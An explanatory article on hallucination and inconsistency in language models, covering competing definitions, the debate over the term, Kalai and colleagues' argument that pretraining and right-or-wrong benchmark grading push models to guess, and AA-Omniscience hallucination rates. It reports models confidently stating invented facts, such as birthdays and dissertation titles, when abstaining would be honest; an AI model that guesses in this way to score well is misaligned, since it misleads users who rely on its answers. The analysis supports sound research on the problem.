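# Hallucination and inconsistent answers in language models that play human roles

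## What hallucination and inconsistency mean

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer users in conversation, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models have two well-known faults. They sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. They also sometimes answer the same question differently when only its wording or setting has changed.

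Hallucination and inconsistency matter most when a model takes the place of a person, such as a respondent in an opinion survey, a participant in an experiment, a character in a conversation, a researcher who cites papers, or a shop assistant. A reader who doubts a date can look it up, but has no way to check the opinions of a survey respondent who doesn't exist.

### How a chat model produces an answer

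A chat model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far (the developer's instructions, the conversation and the user's latest question) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

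Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that after the words "The clinic opened in" a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "2009", 0.3 to "2014" and 0.1 to "2011". The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the most likely token is chosen almost every time. Another setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. With T = 1 and top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and draws only from those, so "2011" is excluded.

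*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) presents these settings as a balance between creativity and factual accuracy. This is partly right, but a low temperature only makes an answer repeatable. If the most likely token is the wrong year, the model will produce the wrong year every time. A reworded question has its own set of token probabilities, so the answer can still change with the wording, even at a low temperature.

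A small trial shows both hallucination and inconsistency. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a completion machine that continues a text, which is often different from answering a question. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Developers first train it on pairs of instructions and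 good responses. Then people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers the second model scores highly. Post-training can also teach the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or outputting "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers train towards reward a guess over an abstention.

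Nothing in the basic loop compares the text with the world. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, makes this point central to its case against the word "hallucination". Many current products search the web or generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. This helps, often a great deal, by adding material to the text that shifts the probabilities, but the same loop still produces the answer.

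### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it first had a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work on sharpening images, in which software added useful detail that the original picture lacked. For text, the survey defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model received, which it calls the most inclusive and standard definition. Many other definitions have followed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey by Maleki and colleagues, who searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. The definition determines what a test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, so two models can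 swap places in a ranking when the definition changes.

An invented example shows the differences. A user asks a model for a summary of this note: "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2009 and moved to its present building in 2014. It has four examination rooms and sees about sixty patients a day." The model writes: "The Alder Street clinic, which opened in 2014 and is run by Dr Helen Marsh, sees about sixty patients a day." The opening year is wrong, and Dr Marsh does not appear in the note.

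**Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination.** Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count any part of a summary that the document does not support as hallucinated, and classify it by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, as when the model took the year 2014 from the note and attached it to the wrong event. An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from elsewhere, as with Dr Marsh. Ji and colleagues use the same two terms but classify output by its logical relation to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

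The two versions give the same result for the clinic example but different results for a case that Maynez and colleagues discuss. A system summarised a news article about the politician Zac Goldsmith and called him "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues classified this error as extrinsic because the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, it is intrinsic because it contradicts the article.

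Neither version requires a hallucination to be false. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators judge each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems wrote most of the summaries, and journalists wrote the rest. More than 70% of the systems' summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems were far weaker than any chat model of 2026, so these rates do not apply to current models. In one example of a correct addition, from another system that the annotators did not judge, the summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never gave. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and defend it, arguing that a good summary may draw on background knowledge. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature is more cautious, because a reader cannot check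 such an addition against the source.

**Faithfulness and factuality.** A second pair of terms separates the two standards that the clinic example mixes. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as output inconsistent with the source, whether or not it is correct, and a factuality hallucination as any false claim, whatever the source contains. The summary's line about Dr Marsh is unfaithful, but it is factual if the clinic has a director of that name. The year could also be unfaithful but factual, if the note's writer made a mistake and the clinic did open in 2014. A summary that gave the note's date of 2009 would then be faithful but false.

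Huang and colleagues base their taxonomy on this split. Factuality hallucinations either contradict known facts or fabricate things that nobody can verify, and a wholly invented Dr Marsh would be a fabrication. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, from the supplied text (the wrong year) or from the answer itself. In their example of the last kind, a model solving an equation correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. They therefore count inconsistency within a single answer as hallucination.

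Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as **plausible falsehoods**, without reference to a source. By this definition, the year is a hallucination if the clinic did not open in 2014, and naming Dr Marsh as its head is one if she does not run it, whether or not the note mentions her. The definition suits questions that come without a document, such as the one about the birthday. Kalai and colleagues keep the older labels, but they use "extrinsic" for a hallucination that contradicts the training data or external reality, not for one that can't be checked against a source. Anyone comparing two papers' "extrinsic" rates needs to check which sense each paper uses.

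**Not grounded in the training data.** *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining hallucination without reference to truth about the world, as output that is inconsistent with either the input (intrinsic) or the training data (extrinsic). In one of the paper's examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true of the world but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

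Their reason is that the two problems have different remedies. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, which adds no knowledge, whereas access to newer documents corrects an out-of-date answer. The definition is hard to apply, though, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the data includes Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist and so cannot be in it. The clinic example shows another difficulty. Suppose an old web page in the training data names Dr Marsh as director, but she has since left. The claim that she is director is plausible but false, and it is not an extrinsic hallucination because the training data supports it. It still counts as intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition, which includes any content that the input does not support, because the note does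 not support it.

**A reference world.** *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, tries to explain why the definitions conflict. In its opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher who studies factual questions might not, because it is true. They disagree because each checks the reply against a different reference world.

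Liu and colleagues turn those assumptions into explicit parts. The reference world W consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible. In practice it may be a document, a database, a chessboard or a snapshot of Wikipedia. A view function V picks out the part of W that is relevant to the input x and open to the model. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when two disagree. Together these fix a truth function that gives every single claim c in the output one of three values:

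T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false.

If the clinic's note is the reference world and overrides everything else, "opened in 2014" is false, "about sixty patients a day" is true, and "run by Dr Helen Marsh" is unknown. Unknown claims are not hallucinations under this definition. If the evaluator adds a rule that the note is complete, so that anything it omits is false, the claim about Dr Marsh is false too. If the reference world is instead the clinic's staff register, someone has to check the register to judge that claim.

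Liu and colleagues present their scheme as covering all the earlier definitions. It clearly covers contradictions, but it catches unsupported additions, the largest class that Maynez and colleagues found, only when the evaluator declares the source complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their own example of a summary. They also concede that someone must decide how to divide free text into claims, that open questions have no complete reference world, and that conflict policies can be subjective. The scheme is useful because it makes the evaluator write these choices down. Its main idea can also be used in a definition loose enough to apply across tasks, in which a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or unsupported, by the standard that applies to the task.

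### When invention is the task

The standard changes most when a model plays a role. A persona is a description of the person or character that a user or developer tells a model to speak as. Suppose the persona is "Anna Reid, 42, a night nurse in a rural hospital", a made-up person. A user asks where she trained, and the model answers, "In Leeds."

The claim about Leeds is fiction rather than an error, although it counts as an extrinsic hallucination under the definitions made for summaries because the persona does not mention Leeds. Šekrst cites a broader definition by Dziri and colleagues that also covers opinions and emotions beyond what the source supports, which would include nearly everything a character says. But a character who could only repeat the persona would be useless, and Maynez and colleagues grant that open-ended writing requires a model to hallucinate in this sense. Ji and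 colleagues note that researchers tolerate more such hallucination in dialogue than in summaries, because a dialogue system should also engage its user. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, the reference world is a fiction whose only settled facts are those in the persona, so the claim about Leeds is unknown, as is a made-up population figure for Freedonia, the imaginary country in a Marx Brothers film.

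Now suppose that Anna Reid is a real person who trained in Cardiff, and that a researcher wrote the persona after interviewing her. Even if the wording of the persona and the answer stays the same, "In Leeds" is now false, because the reference world is her actual life.

Even when a model plays an invented nurse, some false statements are still errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) allows additions in creative writing and dialogue as long as they fit general world knowledge and introduce no false facts. If the nurse tells a user with a real headache that a lethal dose of a painkiller is safe, that is a real error. A sensible policy for conflicts between persona and fact would be to take her biography from the persona and pharmacology from the real world. Some personas need a different policy. For example, a model that stands in for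 people who believe a common myth should repeat the myth in order to represent them well.

### The quarrel over the name

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Applied to a language model, the word implies that the system normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it. The Scientific American essay argues that this is wrong because a language model has no eyes that could fail, unlike Macbeth, whose eyes usually work but fail when he sees the dagger.

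Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer the psychiatric term confabulation, which means producing incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect, often after brain damage. The term implies filling gaps from learned patterns, without perception or, they argue, consciousness. However, it also suggests a memory with gaps in it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* accepts that the behaviour is similar but not the mechanism, since language models have no memory of episodes in a life.

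Some technical work defines confabulation more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the software's random draws. For example, when asked several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time is not confabulating in this sense, and asking it again will not expose the error.

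The Scientific American essay proposes the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The term implies that a model produces true and false outputs in the same way, so it bullshits even when it is right. It also puts the blame for errors on the people who build and use the system. The essay is weakest where it claims that there is little reason to think the outputs connect to any internal representation. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate, and they list several post-training methods that reduce falsehoods. Indifference to truth describes the pretraining objective well, but it fits a finished chat model less well.

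The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied the term most broadly in a December 2023 statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) republished, saying that "hallucination is all LLMs do". He called models "dream machines", said that prompts steer the dream, and noted that people use the word hallucination only when the dream strays into falsehood. This describes the mechanism correctly, because the same process produces every answer. But training on mostly accurate text makes many true continuations more probable than false ones, so models are not correct just by luck, as some people conclude from the statement. Karpathy himself said that the dream ends somewhere useful most of the time.

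In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) examine the metaphors of hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting and find that none of them improves anyone's understanding of the mistakes. They ask what would be lost by giving up mental metaphors altogether. Mike Caulfield complains that people now call any mistake a hallucination, which has made the term "nearly worthless". Liu and colleagues reply that the word is too entrenched to ban. People have kept using it so far, and it is useful when writers state what they count as a hallucination.

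### The two halves of consistency

Consistency has two requirements, and a model can meet either one while failing the other. People can easily confuse it with always giving the same answer.

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to prompts that mean the same. Given the clinic's note, a model should answer 2009 to both "In what year did the clinic open?" and "When did the clinic first take patients?" Sensitivity to meaning, by contrast, means changing the answer when a small change in wording changes what is asked. Adding "in its present building" to the end of the first question should change the answer to 2014.

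A program that answers "2014" to every question has perfect paraphrase consistency but no sensitivity to meaning. A program that reacts to every comma may catch each real change of meaning and still be useless, because it also reacts to changes that don't affect meaning. A test that measures only paraphrase consistency or only sensitivity to meaning will therefore give one of these programs a good mark. Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. An answer flips when a change of wording, or pressure from the user, moves it from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Questions of opinion have no right answer, so answers to them can't flip in this sense, but they can still change for no reason.

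Random sampling makes inconsistency harder to measure. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so 42% of pairs disagree even though the question is the same. An experimenter who asks each of two wordings once and gets different answers therefore cannot tell whether the wording caused the difference. The experimenter can instead ask each wording many times and compare the spread of answers, or set the temperature near 0, though this hides how evenly balanced the model was between the answers.

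It can also be hard to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing. Logically, answering yes to "Should the city allow street musicians?" is equivalent to answering no to "Should the city forbid street musicians?" But "forbid" is the harsher word, and a thoughtful person might answer no to both questions. Test designers have to decide how to treat such cases before testing, much as evaluators of hallucinations have to decide on the reference world.

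### What makes a role human-like

A model has a human-like role when someone uses its output in place of a person's words or decisions, even if everyone knows it is a machine. In some of these roles, the model represents people. A simulated participant is a model that answers in place of a human subject in a survey or experiment, and researchers treat its answers as evidence about humans. A character in a story or training exercise represents one person, real or invented. In other roles, the model does a person's work, such as compiling the references for an article, advising a customer, or setting prices in a shop. A spelling checker does not have a human-like role, and neither does a model that translates a manual.

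People in these positions are expected to meet both demands of consistency. If a nurse gives different answers to "Where did you train?" and "Which school gave you your diploma?", the difference suggests that one answer is untrue, because both questions are about the same fact. "Where did you first work?" is about another fact and should usually get a different answer. A shop assistant who quotes two prices for the same kettle, depending on how the customer phrases the question, has misinformed somebody, and so has one who quotes the same price for kettles that are priced differently. A survey respondent's "yes" is useful to a researcher only if it depends on the question's meaning rather than its word order.

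The same rule applies to the invented nurse, Anna Reid. The model made up her first answer, that she trained in Leeds. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the reference world can include the dialogue so far, and her answer then counts as a fact of the fiction. If she says Glasgow ten minutes later, that is an error, even though she is not a real person.

A model playing a human role does not need to be perfectly accurate or consistent, because people are not. They forget, misread questions and change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. Survey researchers measure how often people give the same answer when asked again later, which is called test-retest consistency. This is the fair standard for a model that stands in for people. If respondents repeat their own answer to a question 80% of the time, a simulated participant that matches them 80% of the time has done about as well as they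 do. A simulated participant that always gives the same answer is unrealistic if people often change theirs.

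## Why models guess at facts they do not know

DeepSeek-V3 guessed three times at Adam Kalai's birthday, and chat models guess at less private facts too. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, a different year and the wrong university. Kalai's actual dissertation was *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. The invented titles were all plausible for a thesis in the field, so a reader would have no reason to doubt them.

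Kalai and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that pretraining produces a model that fills the gaps in its data with plausible guesses. They also argue that models keep guessing after post-training because of incentives, but this claim is harder to check.

### From judging text to writing it

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before post-training. Kalai and colleagues relate its errors to the seemingly easier task of deciding whether a given sentence is valid. Writing only valid sentences in effect requires judging every sentence one might have written, so writing is at least as hard as judging. Their proof expresses this intuition as an inequality.

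Every plausible string, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", belongs either to the set of valid strings, V, or to the set of errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in each set. The training text follows a probability distribution p, and the base model has learned its own distribution, p̂. The proof makes the favorable assumption that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a string in E.

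Now set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Toss a coin. On heads, draw a valid string from the training distribution, and on tails, pick one of the errors at random, each with the same chance. The base model can take this test even though nobody trained it to. It accepts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Its share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv. The result, Corollary 1 in the paper, is:

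err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Let A be the set of strings the model accepts. Then δ is the difference between the probability that the model generates a string in A and the probability that the training distribution produces one.

The inequality comes from counting the two kinds of wrong verdict. Because the coin is fair, 2 · err_iiv equals the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid training text it rejects.

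Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must generate those errors more than a tenth of the time. In general, the share of errors the model accepts is no larger than the probability that it generates an accepted error.

Bounding the rejected valid text takes one more step. By the definition of δ, the share of training text that falls outside A exceeds the share of the model's own output outside A by at most δ. That output consists of errors and valid strings. Each valid string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they add at most |V|/|E|. The share of valid text that the model rejects is therefore at most the probability that it generates a rejected error, plus |V|/|E|, plus δ. The two parts then add up to at most the probability of generating any error, accepted or rejected, plus the two small terms. Rearranging gives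 the corollary.

Invented numbers can show the size of this bound. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem that covers questions, the middle term is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model gets a quarter of the Is-It-Valid verdicts wrong and δ is 0.02, its error rate is at least 2 × 0.25 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 47%. If its verdicts are no better than chance, the bound is close to 100%.

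The argument depends on δ being small, and there is good reason to expect this after pretraining. The usual training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to the text it sees. Suppose someone multiplied the probabilities of all the strings in A by a factor close to 1, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. As the factor moved away from 1, the penalty would initially rise or fall at a rate equal to δ. If δ were not zero, some small adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty, and training would tend to find it. A model with a small δ is calibrated in the weak sense that the total probability it gives to the strings in A is close to their total probability in the training distribution.

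The theorem covers any system that learns to imitate the distribution of a body of text. People often blame hallucination on word-by-word generation, because a model that has already produced "Adam Kalai was born on" must continue with some date, but the proof does not refer to tokens or to predicting one word at a time.

### Facts that appear once

The corollary links a model's errors to err_iiv, which is high when the model cannot tell valid statements from errors. One reason it may be unable to do so is that some facts follow no pattern. A model that has read enough arithmetic can judge a sum it has never seen, but it cannot learn Adam Kalai's birthday by reading about other people's.

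To estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it is about someone whose birthday is not in the data.

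A base model that imitates this source will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the source does. Almost all of these dates will be wrong because the model has no information about them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They use the facts seen once to estimate how many the model never saw, and the model may well reproduce the ones it saw once.

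The "at least 20%" is also a rounded version of the theorem. The full bound is that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than the share of facts seen once, minus 2/364 for birthdays, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18% for a hundred million examples and about 8% for one million. The second half of the theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can build a calibrated model with an error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so for large N the bound could not be much higher.

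*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) presents an earlier theorem about a model that generates text unprompted, without questions or abstentions. It explains better than the later paper why good prediction leads to invention. Its example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant because of the restaurant's reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, because people often write such sentences. A program that writes whole posts by following the same probabilities will produce sentences of the right kind, but nearly all of them will be false. If half of such posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

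Kalai and Vempala say the theorem gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where rules determine the answers, or for errors about facts that tend to appear many times in the training text. They include the titles of published articles among these facts, so invented references need some other explanation. Many facts can still appear only once, because developers remove duplicates from the training text and public meeting notes are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

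Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chat models went as high as 7. The question contains the answer, but DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but no amount of reasoning will recover a birthday that isn't in the training data. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The theorem assumes that the text contains none, and any it does contain can only raise the error rate.

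### What exactly is inevitable

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so it seems to be a counterexample to a theorem about all base models. Applying the formula to this model can test whether it is one.

Suppose 1% of the responses in the training text are "I don't know". The abstaining model gives that response a probability of 1 and every other response a probability of zero. In the Is-It-Valid test it correctly rejects every error, but it also rejects the other 99% of valid text, so 2 · err_iiv is 0.99. The set A contains only "I don't know", which makes up all of the model's output and 1% of the training text, so δ is also 0.99. The two terms cancel, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at least zero or slightly less, which is true of any model.

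A model that recites random passages from error-free training text also makes no errors. But it gives no probability to valid text that it hasn't seen, so δ grows by the missing probability. Both models avoid errors by failing to match the distribution of the text as a whole, which is the goal of pretraining.

Falsehoods are therefore inevitable, at a rate that can be estimated in advance, if three conditions hold: the model matches the statistics of its training text, the text does not settle which statements of some kind are true, and the false statements of that kind far outnumber the true ones. A finished chat model need not meet the first condition. Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", disagreeing with several writers who had claimed that no language model could be free of them. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a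 database of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. Kalai and Vempala also write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, though their title sounds as if it does.

Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Developers can choose how to balance these two failures, and post-training already changes the balance found in the base model. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

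The theorem explains where guessing comes from, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of guessing for the chat models people use. If those models still guess, the cause must be something that happens after pretraining.

### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Many school exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. The same holds for a language model marked this way, however unsure it is. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

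Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know 60 of the answers. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses at all of them and gets 10 right by luck or partial knowledge. Right-or-wrong grading gives the first model 60 and the second 70, although the second made 30 false statements and the first made none. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that guesses.

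Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair response that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

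"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that new hallucination tests are unlikely to solve the problem, because abstaining lowers a model's score on every benchmark with right-or-wrong grading, and a single hallucination test will not outweigh the rest. A verbal tic is easier to fix. If a model opens too many responses with "Certainly", one test for that word is enough, because dropping it doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests.

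The exam argument is sound, but the paper offers no experiment showing that marking is what keeps chat models guessing. Such an experiment would train the same model twice, once under each kind of marking, and compare the results. Post-training also uses people's rankings of answers, and raters may prefer confident answers regardless of how benchmarks are marked. The case for blaming benchmarks rests on how many there are and how closely developers watch them.

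Web search reduces hallucinations by letting a model look up many facts it does not know. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

### A penalty for being wrong

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored and stating the new rule in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points.

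Under this formula, an answer with probability q of being right earns q − (1−q) · t/(1−t) points on average. This is positive when q is greater than t and negative when q is smaller, so t is the break-even point. The effect on an answer with an even chance of being right is as follows.

| Confidence threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score of a guess at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.5 |
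| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at a confidence of two thirds or more.

At t = 0.75, the model in the earlier example that abstained on 40 questions still scores 60 points. The model that guessed gets 70 points for its right answers but loses 3 points for each of its 30 mistakes, so it scores −20.

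Kalai and colleagues note that exams have penalized wrong answers before, as in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Their newer proposal is to tell the model the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, no one model does best at every setting, because a model that seldom answers does well when penalties are high and one that answers freely does well when they are low. A model that is told the threshold can do best at every setting by answering more freely at 0.5 than at 0.9. Testers could check for this by comparing its answers across thresholds. The thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, which helps because nobody can work out how much harm a wrong answer would do to every user.

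Two months after the paper appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applied part of the idea in a new benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions, each with one short answer, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The model has no search or other tools, and is told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know and then names two candidates, its response counts as not attempted and isn't penalized.

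The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this sets a confidence threshold of 0.5, but the instructions don't state it. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, while GPT-5 gave more correct answers but guessed too often to benefit. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues report this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, but the result also reflects how often the models of late 2025 guessed when they should have abstained.

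Established benchmarks have changed more slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, on 27 October. In that version, 10% of a model's score comes from its accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from avoiding wrong answers on it. A revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam counts for another 10%, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as still graded right or wrong.

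Even a 5% weight discourages some guessing on the AA-Omniscience questions. For a model like Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets 58% of the 3,000 questions right, one more correct answer adds about 0.0029 points to an index out of 100, and one more wrong answer subtracts about 0.0040. A guess therefore raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above about 58%. A model's developers can calculate this threshold, but the model's instructions don't include it. On most of the other tests in the index, admitting ignorance still adds nothing to the score.

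### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience also yields a figure that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. News reports often quote it, and it is easy to misread. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often the model is wrong overall.

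Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Out of 100 typical questions, Carbon answers 58 correctly. It gives a wrong answer to 11% of the other 42, which is fewer than 5 questions.

The same can be done for Argon, whose accuracy is 48%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy follows from two published figures. Its score of 48 is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it doesn't get right. It therefore gets about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong.

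| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Compared with Carbon, Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Someone who can check every answer may want the extra right answers, but someone who minds a wrong answer at least as much as they value a right one should prefer Carbon.

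The newest figures are higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort settings. It ranks Astra second among all models for accuracy but gives no accuracy figure for either model. If Astra answered 65% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

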